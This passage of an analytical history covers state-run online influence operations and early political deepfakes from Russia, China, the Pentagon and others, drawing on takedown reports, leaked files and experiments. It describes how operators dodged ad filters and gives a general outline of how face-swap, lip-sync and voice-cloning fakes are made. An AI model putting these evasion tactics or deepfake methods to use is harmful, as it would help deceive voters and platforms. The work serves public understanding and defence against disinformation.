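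After a takedown, operators have to guess what gave them away, but when they submit an advertisement they soon learn whether the filters have blocked it. *Old Meets New in Online Influence* (Goldstein, 2024) described how the operators of Doppelganger, the Russian campaign of copied news sites, used this feedback. When Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, blocked one of their ads, they resubmitted it with slight changes to its look. They also tried different pairings of caption and picture, some about politics and some about croissants. They could learn from the results what the filter would accept, but nothing about readers.

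Frequent removals also change which methods are worth using. Suppose a persona gains ten followers a day and faces the same risk of removal every day. If that risk is 1%, the persona lasts 100 days on average and ends with about 1,000 followers. If it is 50%, the persona lasts two days on average and ends with about 20, so inventing a life story for it gains the operator little. The operator would do better to make cheap, disposable accounts, pay for reach, or work through people and places the platform cannot remove. Between them, operations in this period tried all three.

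### Two networks in Libya

Yevgeny Prigozhin, who funded the Internet Research Agency, also had ties to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company. In 2019 its soldiers were supporting Khalifa Haftar, a commander trying to take Tripoli from Libya's internationally recognised government. Grossman, Bush and DiResta (2019), in *Evidence of Russia-Linked Influence Operations in Africa*, identified 11 Facebook pages that supported either Haftar or a son of the former dictator Muammar Gaddafi. All had appeared within a month of one another and claimed to be Libyan, but most of their managers were in Egypt and none was in Libya. The four that posed as regional news services each had 30,000 to 50,000 followers.

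Facebook removed these pages in October 2019. In December 2020 it removed a second, much larger Prigozhin network of 126 pages and 211 profiles, which also targeted Sudan and Syria. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Stoking Conflict by Keystroke* describes the Libyan part as more ambitious and sophisticated than its predecessor. Some of the operators were now in Libya, and they seem to have handed part of the work to the media staff of Haftar's army. One outlet, Stop Terror, ran a daily podcast. Goldstein and Grossman note that an outlet in the second network had a physical presence, with branded merchandise.

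Prigozhin's people already knew how to run media offline before Facebook's first removal, so the podcast and merchandise of 2020 may owe more to that experience than to anything Facebook did. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Blurring the lines of media authenticity* describes a leaked memo from his organisation dated 20 March 2019, seven months before the removal. In it, the organisation claimed a half share in a pro-Gaddafi television station and a pro-Haftar newspaper with a print run of 300,000. It had also advised a second station on its broadcasts. Russians had put out a newspaper in Madagascar in 2018.

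The reliance on local staff could be a lesson from an earlier exposure. *Leaks, Lies, and Altered Tape* (Brandt and Frankland, 2020) notes that investigators had identified many of the Internet Research Agency's American personas through registration data that did not match their supposed location. Staff who live in the region create fewer such mismatches. They also know the language and the politics, and an operator might hire them for those reasons alone.

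The television station's operators reacted to a different signal, complaints from viewers. In December 2019 its reporting began to favour Haftar. Gaddafi loyalists noticed at once, coined the word "Hafterization" for the change in their channel, and mocked it in verse. The station backed off and at one point called Haftar a war criminal, and other viewers then asked why it had turned on the army. No document explains who ordered either change, but the complaints showed what the station's real audience thought, which a count of likes would have hidden.

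### Accounts that lasted minutes

Secondary Infektion was a Russian operation named in allusion to the KGB's AIDS disinformation campaign, popularly known as Operation Infektion. Facebook found the first of its accounts in May 2019, and Graphika then spent months tracing the rest. *Exposing Secondary Infektion* (Nimmo, François and colleagues, 2020) documents at least 2,500 pieces of content in seven languages, which the operators had posted on more than 300 platforms since January 2014. Much of it relied on forged letters and screenshots, often in poor English. One late post blamed Covid-19 on a secret American weapons laboratory in Kazakhstan. The Russian organisation that ran the operation is unknown.

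At first the operators built personas. The most successful, which Graphika called the Blue Man after its tinted photograph of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, wrote at least 226 posts in fluent, sarcastic Russian and got replies from readers. In mid-2016 the operators dropped most of the others and came to rely on accounts they used once and abandoned. One Reddit account posted its only story 14 minutes after it was created, and another account, on a German forum about China, was in use for seven minutes.

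These habits made the operation very hard to trace, because finding one story gave investigators no link to the next. They also meant that every post came from an account with no followers. Graphika had never studied an operation that achieved less for the effort. Many Reddit communities automatically rejected the posts because the accounts were too new. The operators almost certainly noticed, but they continued in the same way for years.

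The operators did show some interest in their readers. In 2018 the Blue Man persona asked users of one forum to rate five Russian-language sites for qualities such as entertainment value, and soon afterwards it was active on only two platforms. But this was one persona in one language. Nimmo and colleagues suggest that the operators may have been working to production quotas, or to some measure outsiders cannot see. Under a quota a post counts whether or not anyone reads it, so it makes sense to post from throwaway accounts.

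The operators switched to throwaway accounts three years before the first known removal, so they were not reacting to a takedown of their own. Graphika's team wondered whether the uproar over the stolen Democratic emails had made them cautious, or whether they had decided that an audience was not worth the risk. Their response to exposure in 2019 was clearer. They posted much less and almost stopped posting in English, while continuing in Russian.

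Only one Secondary Infektion story drew wide attention, and it used documents that were apparently genuine. In October 2019 the operators posted leaked papers from trade talks between Britain and the United States. Jeremy Corbyn, leader of the opposition Labour Party, presented them to the press shortly before the general election. The posts seem to have gone unnoticed until somebody emailed the material to activists and the party, so the method the operators had repeated thousands of times probably contributed very little.

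### From spam to imaginary Americans

The pro-Chinese network Spamouflage made little effort to hide. Graphika's *Spamouflage Dragon Goes to America* describes how the network's operators initially used hijacked or repurposed accounts to post political videos in Chinese. Clusters of fake accounts then shared the videos and commented on them to make them look popular. *Dracula's Botnet* (Nimmo, 2020) identified one set of Twitter accounts that amplified the network in between automated quotations from Bram Stoker's *Dracula*. Because accounts like these cost so little, losing them did the network little harm.

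Operations also survived removals by spreading their accounts across many platforms. In August 2023, Meta's *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration* connected activity on more than 50 apps, from Facebook and TikTok to small forums, and linked it to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. A removal by any one company left most of the operation in place. Investigators had already seen many of the pieces but had not been able to confirm that they were part of one operation.

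By 2024 some of the operators were trying a method closer to the Internet Research Agency's. In April Elise Thomas of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, described a handful of accounts on X, formerly Twitter, that posed as supporters of Donald Trump. The American conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones shared a post from one of them. In September Graphika reported 15 accounts on X and one on TikTok that claimed to belong to Americans or to American campaigners. A TikTok video mocking Joe Biden reached 1.5 million views, but most of the other posts drew little attention.

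The use of personas suggests that the operators were learning, though possibly from other people's results. Anyone in Beijing could read the detailed American reports on how the Internet Research Agency had built its personas. One success among 16 accounts is too few to show that the new method worked better than chance. The spam continued alongside the personas, and the operators experimented with AI-generated news presenters, so they seem to have been adding methods without dropping the old one. Removals set them back further when they lose personas, because a fake American with a following takes months to rebuild, while a spam account can be replaced within an hour.

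### A copied newspaper without its address

The Doppelganger campaign provides the most detailed record of operators and a platform reacting to each other. Meta first reported it in 2022 and later attributed it to two Russian companies, one of them the Social Design Agency. *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024) describes how the campaign's methods on Meta's apps had changed, and Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) covers what happened next.

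| Period | What the operators did on Meta's apps | What Meta did |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Linked to copies of news sites whose addresses looked almost right | Blocked the copied sites |
| 2023 to early 2024 | Sent readers through intermediate addresses, many of them random strings | Blocked those too |
| From April 2024 | Stopped sharing links and put the message in the ad itself | Blocked most ads, and adjusted its filters to altered spellings |
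| January to May 2026 | Stopped for over a month, came back with ads about Hungary's election, then returned to France and Germany | Removed the Hungarian material before the vote |

The early copies could fool a hurried reader because both the page and its address looked like a real newspaper's. The later addresses looked wrong even at a glance, and according to Meta, fewer people clicked on them. Without links, the operators could no longer send people from these apps to the copied newspapers that gave the campaign its name. To get past the filters, they also broke up words in their ads with stray punctuation, which left some ads barely legible. Real users replied that the ads were Russian propaganda.

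An unreadable ad would have been of little use to operators who wanted to persuade anybody. Franklin and colleagues wondered whether it served any purpose beyond recording that someone had placed it. In CyberScoop's *Russian influence op keeps trying but struggles to win hearts and minds*, Meta official David Agranovich made the related point that contractors get paid to keep trying for as long as the client wants. He also expected them to exploit their notoriety, since each public exposure helps make a contractor look formidable. For such a firm, a takedown is a routine setback and can even be useful publicity.

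### The Pentagon buys an audience

Democracies have also run covert networks. The removals of December 2020 included a network that operated in Mali and the Central African Republic and was linked to the French military. Prigozhin's people were running a rival network in the Central African Republic, and each side tried to expose the other.

The American case is better documented. In August 2022 the Stanford Internet Observatory and Graphika published a study of well over 100 Pentagon-linked accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed. The operators used invented people, computer-generated portraits and sham news outlets to praise American policy and criticise Russia, Iran and China, mainly for audiences in the Middle East and Central Asia. The tweets got little attention, averaging 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets each, according to figures from the study quoted by the blog Naked Capitalism (2022).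 The two accounts with the most followers in Twitter's data openly declared their connection to the US military, so in this case secrecy did not make the covert accounts more popular.

A month later the *Washington Post* reported that the Pentagon had ordered a review of its clandestine online operations. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) examines what may have come next. DiResta, a co-author of the 2022 study, found seven related news sites, the earliest from 2023, aimed at readers from Latin America to Ukraine and the Pacific. She saw no sign of fake personas promoting them, but a military contractor, General Dynamics Information Technology, was running Google ads for all seven.

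On X, the sites' main accounts had over 67 million views combined. More than 56 million of those went to the Spanish account of *Entorno Diario*, a site for Latin America, which posted 227 tweets and averaged nearly 250,000 views each. The site's English account posted similar material 135 times and drew 2,426 views, or 18 each. A gap that large is hard to explain except by paid promotion. X has no comprehensive public archive of ads, so DiResta had to infer the payment from the way views rose sharply and then fell almost to zero.

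Bought views are a poor measure of persuasion because they mostly reflect the budget. The people who replied appear to have been real, so their reactions are more informative than any the 2022 accounts could have collected from one another. Some were suspicious, and DiResta counted 31 requests to Grok, X's chatbot, to check *Entorno Diario*'s claims. The site would have passed many such checks. In the 42 articles she examined closely, she found one major factual error, a confusion between two criminal gangs. The site's slant came from its choice of what to cover. About 70% of the articles she recovered mentioned China, and none seemed to present China's role in the region favourably. Across the network, she found only one user who correctly identified the US government as the funder.

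It is uncertain whether the Pentagon learnt this from its embarrassment. DiResta puts it conditionally, and she could not establish who commissions or approves the sites. The military had also been running foreign-language news sites with the same contractor since about 2008, at first openly acknowledging its sponsorship. The new sites disclose US government funding in general terms, but not on the social media profiles where most readers would come across them. They may therefore be the old programme with a vaguer label and a larger advertising budget, after the fake accounts that once helped it became a liability.

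### Worse operations, or better hidden ones

Franklin and colleagues argued in 2024 that Meta's pressure lowers the quality of an operation, and Meta repeated the claim in 2026. The best evidence is that Doppelganger's operators stopped using copied sites, comments, invented brands and links on Meta's apps but kept using all of them elsewhere. A general change of plan would have shown up everywhere, so Meta's blocking very probably caused the difference.

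The comparison can't show that the operation as a whole got worse. Meta judged quality by what it saw on its own apps, and Franklin and colleagues admitted that their view of the rest of the internet was limited. The operators kept updating the copied sites, presumably because readers were still reaching them from somewhere. Goldstein explained that when one platform cracks down, propagandists have reason to build up accounts where the rules or enforcement are weaker. He suggested comparing Doppelganger's activity across platforms, which would test the claim far better than Meta's figures alone.

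Meta's 2026 report also describes a network, run from France and Spain with likely Russian backing, that avoided the company's rules on political advertising by first running patriotic ads with no political content. Once the pages had followers, the operators posted political content on them for free. Before Meta removed the 24 pages, around 184,200 accounts followed them. Some of those followers may have been worthless, but this adaptation to enforcement appears to have produced a larger audience than most of the networks in the report had.

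The opposing view is that exposure mainly teaches operators to hide. Brandt and Frankland argued in 2020 that Russian operations were becoming more targeted and harder to detect by renting real people's accounts and recruiting local activists, partly in response to the platforms. Goldstein and Grossman give the example of profile photos. Researchers used to catch fake accounts by tracing their stolen photos to the original owners, so operators turned to AI-generated faces, which have no original owner. The first takedown to include such faces on a large scale came in December 2019, and at least seven followed in 2020. When Twitter suspended the Ghana operation's accounts, the operation renamed its Instagram accounts all at once.

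Both views can be right about the same change, because hiding usually reduces reach. Goldstein's examples include a network from India that let only its accounts' friends see their posts, which kept out investigators but also nearly everyone else. Secondary Infektion went furthest in giving up reach to stay hidden. Forced adaptation is more dangerous when operators find a way to survive without losing their audience. The candidates from these years are local partners, paid advertising and genuine leaks passed to journalists or politicians. Platforms have the least power over these methods because the partners are real people, the ads are legal and the documents are genuine.

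The public record is bound to favour Meta's side of the argument, since it contains only operations that somebody caught. For example, pressure might make 40 out of 100 operations clumsier and the other 60 better at hiding. If investigators then caught 80% of the clumsy ones and 10% of the rest, they would publish 32 cases of decline and six of improvement. Readers would conclude that pressure had made 84% of operations worse, when the true figure was 40%.

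Other distortions are harder to measure. Goldstein and Grossman's 147 takedowns cover only Facebook and Twitter, and the two researchers repeatedly saw an operation's channels on the messaging app Telegram carry on after those platforms had removed everything else. The count includes some operations twice and probably overrepresents the countries where investigators look hardest. Spam filters have also destroyed evidence, so nobody will ever recover all of Secondary Infektion's posts. The supply of new evidence has shrunk as well. Meta used to show outside researchers many networks before removing them, but Goldstein thought this had slowed by late 2024. The company published threat reports every quarter until May 2025 and, according to its own list, has since published roughly two a year.

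## The first political deepfakes and the first experiments on them, 2018 to 2023

The AI-generated portraits that operators began using in 2019 showed people who did not exist. Faking a video of a real politician speaking was harder, and for several years few people could do it well. In April 2018 the American news site BuzzFeed published a video in which Barack Obama seemed to insult Donald Trump, until a split screen showed the comedian Jordan Peele speaking the lines. BuzzFeed meant it as a warning, and millions of people watched it. That same month, Indian WhatsApp users were sharing a video of two men on a motorbike snatching a child from the street. Someone had taken it from a Pakistani public information film and cut the ending, in which one of the men held up a sign asking people to look after their children. Mobs looking for kidnappers killed at least nine people over eight weeks.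 The video that prompted the attacks was a cheapfake, which anyone with basic editing software could have made.

### How the fakes were made

Face-swapping puts one person's face on another person's body. To put a politician's face on an actor, the maker usually trains a program on thousands of pictures of both people. The program's encoder learns to reduce any face to a short set of numbers that record its expression, angle and lighting. Two decoders each learn to rebuild one person's face from those numbers. The maker then runs each frame of the actor through the encoder and rebuilds it with the politician's decoder, which produces the politician's face with the actor's expression. Hobbyists could do this with free programs such as DeepFaceLab, but they still needed plenty of footage, a powerful graphics card, a long training run and an actor of roughly the right build.

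Lip-syncing keeps genuine footage and changes only the mouth. A model learns which mouth shapes go with which sounds. The maker then gives it a new soundtrack and pastes the mouth it generates into every frame. The soundtrack can come from an impersonator, as it did with Peele, or from voice cloning. Voice cloning software turns written text into a chart of how strong each pitch is from moment to moment, then turns the chart into speech that sounds like a particular person. At first it needed hours of that person's speech with an exact transcript.

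For an experiment in 2019, a Dutch team made a five-second deepfake of a leading Christian Democrat joking about the crucifixion. *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (Dobber, Metoui and colleagues, 2020) describes how they made it. They collected about 25 hours of public video to train a model of his lips, then transcribed 12 hours of his speech to train a second model on his voice.

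Deepfakes soon became easier to make. Wav2lip, a free program released in 2020, could redraw the lips of people who had not appeared in its training footage. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist quoted in GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*, estimated that one minute of someone's speech and a $5-a-month service can be enough to clone a voice. The Dutch team had used 12 hours of speech. Fake audio is also easier to pass off as real than fake video, because there are no lips to watch and listeners may blame odd noises on a bad recording.

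### A sick president in Gabon

The first suspected deepfake that people linked to a coup was probably a genuine video. Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, went abroad for medical treatment in October 2018 and stayed out of sight while his government gave vague and conflicting accounts of his health. In December his vice-president said Bongo had had a stroke. On New Year's Eve the government released a two-minute address in which Bongo sat stiffly and spoke in an unfamiliar rhythm. A week later a group of soldiers tried and failed to seize power.

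Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019) set out the arguments over the address. Bruno Ben Moubamba, who had twice run against Bongo, called it a deepfake because the eyes moved out of time with the jaw. Other critics counted about 13 blinks in two minutes, less than half the normal rate. Farid thought something looked wrong, and the detection firm Deeptrace Labs thought the video was probably not a deepfake, but neither would give a definite verdict. Marc Ona Essangui, an activist who suspected the government of hiding the president's condition, believed that the man in the video was Bongo and that a stroke could explain the changes. Later evidence favours his view. According to MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad*, forensic analysis has not shown that the video was a deepfake, and makeup, poor health and cosmetic surgery are likelier explanations.

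Internet Without Borders' *Gabon* lists the address among the triggers of the coup attempt. The soldiers cited its oddness as a sign that something was wrong with the president, and a genuine video of a sick man would support that argument as well as a fake would. A Gabonese news site was already asking in January whether the address was a deepfake, but there is no evidence that the soldiers acted on that suspicion. The case is related to the liar's dividend, in which someone escapes blame by calling genuine evidence a deepfake, but here the government's opponents raised the doubts, and they had reason to after months of official evasion.

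### Zelensky's false surrender

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers broke into the television channel Ukraine 24. They used its news ticker to tell Ukrainians to lay down their arms and to claim that President Volodymyr Zelensky had fled Kyiv. Michigan Public (2022) reported that a video in which Zelensky seemed to call for surrender also appeared briefly on the channel's website. DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022) examined a copy on a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel and found that the file was created two hours before it was posted. Users of VKontakte, a Russian social network, spread the same message.

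The attackers had put more care into the delivery than into the video. The hack gave the message a broadcaster's authority, but the video showed Zelensky's head on a pale, motionless body. A journalist quoted by Fortune (2022) called it one of the worst deepfakes he had seen. Ukrainian officials had warned two weeks earlier that a fake surrender might come. Zelensky quickly filmed a reply dismissing the claims as a childish provocation, and an article on the digital newsstand Magzter reported that the reply had more than 5 million views. Meta removed the fake and alerted other platforms. The Taiwan FactCheck Center (2022) reported that the fake had not spread widely on social media, though it lasted longer on the Russian internet.

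Nobody has reported a Ukrainian unit that surrendered because of the video, but the fake was easy to refute because Zelensky was free, in contact with the press and on camera almost daily. John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that studies digital attacks, warned against assuming that later attempts would be as badly made. Nobody has established who made the video, so it is also unclear which audience they cared about. According to DFRLab, some Russian commenters guessed that Zelensky had posted the video in desperation and then changed his mind, so his denial did not settle the matter among people who already distrusted him.

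### Wolf News

Spamouflage, the pro-Chinese spam network, tried a cheaper kind of deepfake in late 2022. It promoted two videos in which news presenters for an invented outlet called Wolf News read commentary in English. One presenter accused the US government of hypocrisy over gun violence, and the other stressed the importance of US-Chinese cooperation. Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It* reports that its analysts first took the presenters for paid actors, then found the same two faces in unrelated marketing videos, including one in which the man introduces himself as an avatar. Both avatars came from the catalogue of Synthesia, a British company whose customers type a script and receive a video within minutes, for as little as $30 a month.

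This was the first time Graphika had seen a state-aligned operation use video of invented people. Neither video reached 300 views. The scripts were full of grammatical mistakes, and the operation promoted the videos with fake accounts, a method it had used for years. Its content was already cheap to make but had no audience, so making it even more cheaply didn't help. The $30 spent on the subscription would have bought about 6,000 views through social media advertising, at a typical price of $5 per thousand.

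Within weeks, unidentified operators were using the same tools to make videos aimed at Burkina Faso. Popular Science's *This fictitious news show is entirely produced by AI and deepfakes* reported that Synthesia, whose rules already banned political content, told the *New York Times* that it took full responsibility and had banned the customers concerned. The company's four moderators had found hate speech easier to spot than propaganda, which can look much like a corporate announcement.

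### Two days before Slovakia's election

On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a recording of just over two minutes began to circulate. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the investigative journalist Monika Tódová seemed to plan to rig the election by buying Roma votes, manipulating the count and bribing journalists. Someone had cloned their voices and laid the audio over still photographs with subtitles. Tódová told The Dial (*How to Deepfake an Election*, 2023) that she first thought it too silly for anyone to believe. Then friends wrote to her that their university-educated colleagues had believed it.

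*Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) traces how the recording spread. At 12:05 Štefan Harabin, a pro-Russian former justice minister, forwarded it to his Telegram channel from a private account called "Gabika Ha". The recording has not been traced further back than that account. About 13,000 people saw it on Harabin's channel. Around 15:00 Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook, where his posts drew some 50,000 views. The news agency AFP, which checks facts for Meta in Slovakia, estimated that the recording had more than 100,000 views on Facebook in total and another 30,000 on a single Instagram post. People also shared it by chain email.

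Slovak law bans campaigning in the 48 hours before polls open, which limited what the media and the government could publish about the recording. The police could only warn in general terms about fake recordings made with AI. Meta's policy on manipulated media covered doctored video but not audio, according to Vumetric's *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia* (2023). Shortly before ten that night, AFP published its finding that the recording was false, and Meta began blocking posts late that evening, so the recording had most of a day to spread.

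Šimečka's party lost to Robert Fico's pro-Russian Smer party by 18% to 23%, although exit polls had put it several points ahead. The Times' *Was Slovakia election the first swung by deepfakes?* (2023) asked whether the fakes could explain the gap. The gap isn't evidence that they changed votes, because exit polls ask people how they have just voted and would have picked up any such change. It points instead to a fault in the polls. Tomáš Valášek, vice-president of Šimečka's party, offered a likely reason, which was that many Fico supporters refused to talk to pollsters because they thought the pollsters were part of a plot to rig the election. He also said that, by his party's own analysis, it had done better than its rivals among late deciders.

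The size of the margin is another reason to doubt that the recording decided the election. Smer won by about 148,000 votes, so the recording would have had to move some 74,000 people from Progressive Slovakia to Smer. That is more than half of the 130,000 views that AFP counted, even if every view came from a different voter. An analyst at Gerulata, a Slovak company that tracks disinformation, thought that hundreds of thousands had heard it. If 500,000 had, about one in seven would still have had to switch.

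The recording may have worked in another way, by bringing out voters who already disliked Šimečka. Veronika Hincová Frankovská of the fact-checking group Demagog.sk raised this possibility in *The Times*, and *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues for it at length, though it describes its own analysis as speculative. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, report that only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election and that over half believed claims about election manipulation. They think these attitudes, together with long-standing sympathy for Russia and years of disinformation, explain Fico's victory better than one recording does. Politicians had been encouraging suspicion of election manipulation for months, and the recording's makers fitted their accusation to it.

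It is unknown who they were or whether they did so deliberately. On the same day, Russia's foreign intelligence service accused Washington of trying to fix the election for Progressive Slovakia. The Russian state news agency carried that statement at 11:43, before the recording reached Harabin's channel, but Slovak officials could not prove a link. The police first decided that the recording was too unpersuasive to investigate, then closed a second inquiry in October 2024 without finding its author. A prosecutor ordered a third inquiry, according to CEDMO's *How AI-generated content influenced parliamentary elections in Slovakia*.

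The campaign included several other clips with cloned voices. In one, Šimečka planned to raise the price of beer. In another, released by the extremist outlet Kulturblog, the president endorsed a far-right candidate. The far-right Republic party also cloned voices for two of its own videos, according to the AI Incident Database. At least some of the clips had different makers, so the series was not one operator testing variations. The makers all had the same new tools, but only the election-rigging recording drew a mass audience.

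### What the first experiments found

Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick, who study political communication at Loughborough University, published the first experiment in 2020. They showed 2,005 British adults one of three versions of the BuzzFeed video. Two versions, lasting 4 and 26 seconds, stopped before Peele appeared, and the third was the full video. They asked whether Obama had ever called Trump by the insult in the video. Overall, about one person in six said yes, a third didn't know and half said no. People who saw a shortened version were no more likely to be deceived than those who saw the full one, but more of them were unsure (just over a third, against just over a quarter). Those who were unsure trusted news on social media less.

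In *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*, Vaccari and Chadwick used this result to warn of a spiral in which uncertainty leads to distrust and distrust to cynicism. The experiment tested only the first step. It also lacked a control group that watched no video, and some people would presumably answer "don't know" when asked whether a former president had ever used a certain word, even without seeing a video.

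In October 2019 Dobber and colleagues showed 278 Dutch people either the fake joke about the crucifixion or the original clip, then measured their attitudes to the politician and his party. Those who saw the fake thought less of the politician but no less of his party. Among a small group of the Christians, whom the team treated as the target audience, those who saw the fake thought less of the party too. A sample of 278 can reliably detect only differences of about eight points or more on a 100-point scale, assuming a standard deviation of 25, so a statistically significant result is likely to exaggerate the true effect. The experiment had no text version, so it can't show whether a written report of the same joke would have done as much damage.

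In 2021, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues compared video with text using 72 genuine persuasive political clips. They showed 7,609 Americans each message as a video, as a detailed transcript or not at all. People were more likely to believe an event had happened if they saw the video. The format made much less difference to their attitudes and intentions, where the gap between video and transcript was no bigger than the gap between transcript and no message.

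In autumn 2020 Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger compared fake video with other kinds of fake by showing 5,724 Americans an imitation Facebook feed. Most of the feeds included an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, who had recently run for the Democratic presidential nomination, as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text story or a comic sketch. The other feeds contained an ordinary attack advertisement or nothing false. According to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, the video deceived 42% of those who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%. The video made people dislike Warren slightly more than the audio and text did, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the video did not do significantly more damage than the attack advertisement. With about 950 people in each of six groups, the researchers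 could reliably detect a gap between video and text only if it reached about six percentage points, so they could rule out a large advantage for video but not a modest one.

In a second test the same people tried to pick out the fakes among eight news videos. Their success varied widely with the subject. Only 21% spotted a fake in which Hillary Clinton criticised her opponent's tax plan, while 89% spotted one in which Trump resigned. Party loyalty affected their view of genuine footage more than of fakes. A liar's dividend depends on people disbelieving genuine footage, and only 20% of the Democrats, compared with half of the Republicans, accepted a real recording of Obama telling the Russian president that he would have more room to negotiate after his election.

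Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, studied what people use to detect a fake. They ran five experiments with 2,215 participants, who mostly judged real and invented speeches by Trump and Joe Biden. The first, with 501 people, used actors imitating the presidents' voices, and a later one, with 1,006 people, used cloned voices. In the last, 200 people heard, watched or read speeches without being told that any might be fake, and wrote down what came to mind.

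| Format | Correct answers, actors' voices | Correct answers, cloned voices | Fakes that drew suspicion unprompted | Genuine speeches that drew suspicion unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| Audio | 81% | 65% | 13.0% | 8.6% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% | 32.4% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so people who had only the words could barely tell an invented speech from a real one. Sound and pictures helped them, though one would expect the opposite if video were uniquely deceptive. But the last two columns are closer to ordinary life, where nobody asks people to look for fakes. In those tests, two-thirds of the fake videos passed without comment, and fake audio aroused little more suspicion than genuine audio. The Slovak recording also had cloned voices and almost nothing to look at, which was the format that helped listeners least.

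### No worse than other lies

By the summer of 2023 many researchers had concluded that deepfakes were no worse than other lies. Lucas saw little evidence that they were especially good at fooling voters. In August the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told *The Economist* that there was still "not one convincing case" of a deepfake making a difference in politics (quoted in *Artificial intelligence and democracy*). Simon and Altay (2025) similarly argued in *Don’t Panic (Yet)* that people had overestimated AI's influence on the 2024 elections.

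Wittenberg's finding depends least on the quality of the fakes, because her team used real footage, and no fake can be more realistic than that. The footage persuaded people little more than a transcript did, so better software would not change the result. The footage did make people more likely to believe that the event had happened, which might still help an operator.

Studies found that people can spot fakes, or believe them no more readily than text, but those results depend on the clips that researchers had. Groh's team gave 302 people the same fake speeches with two kinds of soundtrack, and participants identified 83% of those with an actor's voice and 72% of those with a cloned voice. Another test, with 206 people, used only genuine footage, some of it dubbed by actors. People detected the actors' voices about 85% of the time from sound alone, but only about 75% of the time with the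 video, which made the false voices more believable. Nearly all these clips also showed famous people facing the camera, whose voices and habits the audience knew well. Voters usually know far less about how a local council candidate speaks and behaves. Later experimenters have repeated the tests with much more realistic fakes.

Lucas's team found that the more scandalous a fake was, the fewer people believed it, which suggests that operators must choose between a damaging fake and a convincing one. The trade-off is weaker when the audience already half-believes the scandal. Most of the clips in these experiments showed politicians saying things that would have surprised nearly everyone, such as Trump announcing his resignation, whereas over half of Slovaks already suspected that someone would rig their election.

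Detection rates also ranged from 21% to 89% across clips, a much wider spread than the differences in deception between video, audio and text. An average over a few clips is therefore a poor guide to the next one. Vaccari and Chadwick tested one deepfake, as did Dobber's team. Groh and colleagues thought the danger might lie in a single, highly polished video, and an operator who makes many fakes needs only one to succeed. If each clip had a 1 in 20 chance of being convincing enough to spread, an operator who released 20 would have a 64% chance of at least one success.

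## How operators measure their own success: leaked files and work reports, 2022 to 2026

An operator who releases twenty fakes in the hope that one will succeed has to find out which one did and satisfy whoever pays for the work. Outsiders rarely see this part, but since 2024 the FBI has published internal papers of the Social Design Agency, the Moscow contractor behind Doppelganger, and someone has leaked thousands more of its files to journalists. OpenAI has also caught operators in China and the Philippines using ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors and clients. These documents contain many figures, but hardly any measure whether readers changed their minds.

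### Reporting to the Kremlin

The Social Design Agency is a public relations firm that specialises in election campaigns. Its founder, Ilya Gambashidze, ran Doppelganger with a sister company, Structura, for Vladimir Putin's Presidential Administration. Sergei Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff, supervised the work. In September 2024 the US government moved to seize 32 web addresses that the campaign had used. An FBI agent explained the grounds in the US Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), drawing on Gambashidze's notes about at least 20 meetings at the Presidential Administration between April 2022 and April 2023.

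Gambashidze's notes largely record what Kiriyenko liked. In April 2022 Gambashidze marked some ideas as "well received" and others as needing work. In July Kiriyenko called the project an impossible task and went back on his agreement to cover five countries, so the group decided to focus on Germany. In August Gambashidze noted that articles would go to Kiriyenko's office and that three had been well received so far. In January 2023 he recorded that the group had reported to "the President", whom the FBI agent takes to be Putin, and that officials expected fake news from the firm every day.

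Kiriyenko's opinion was probably the quickest feedback the firm had, and it could arrive before any German had seen the article. The KGB's Moscow panel had also done most of its selecting before release. A firm guided by such opinions learns what a Kremlin official finds convincing, which is not necessarily what persuades Germans. Someone at the meetings saw the problem, because minutes from January 2023 include an instruction to write as one German to another.

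### Quotas and a target in the polls

Many of the firm's targets were for output. After platforms began blocking the copied news sites, its staff planned to post 60,000 comments a month in France and Germany combined, or about 2,000 a day. For a campaign in Ukraine, each article was to come with ten ready-made comments and three teasers. The Record's *DOJ seizes dozens of domains used in Russian influence campaigns* reports that some staff had a daily quota of three to four pictures, videos and memes. Managers can check whether staff meet such targets without knowing whether anybody read the material.

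For the United States, the firm proposed 200 Twitter accounts, four for each state, with half of them dormant. The network was to have a million followers within a year, or 10,000 for each active account if the dormant ones attracted none. Followers are at least a reaction from outside the firm, although operators can buy them, as they can likes.

The firm also had targets for public opinion. According to Jukes, in *'Engineering Human Souls'*, one document defined success in Germany as the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) polling at 20%, and another set the same figure for Marine Le Pen's National Rally in France. These targets are the closest thing in the files to a measure of persuasion, but they are a poor one, because both parties could have reached 20% without the firm's help. The National Rally had already won 18.7% in the first round of the June 2022 parliamentary election.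 The AfD reached 20% in national polls in the summer of 2023, when many Germans were angry about inflation, migration and a new law on home heating, and it won 20.8% at the election of February 2025.

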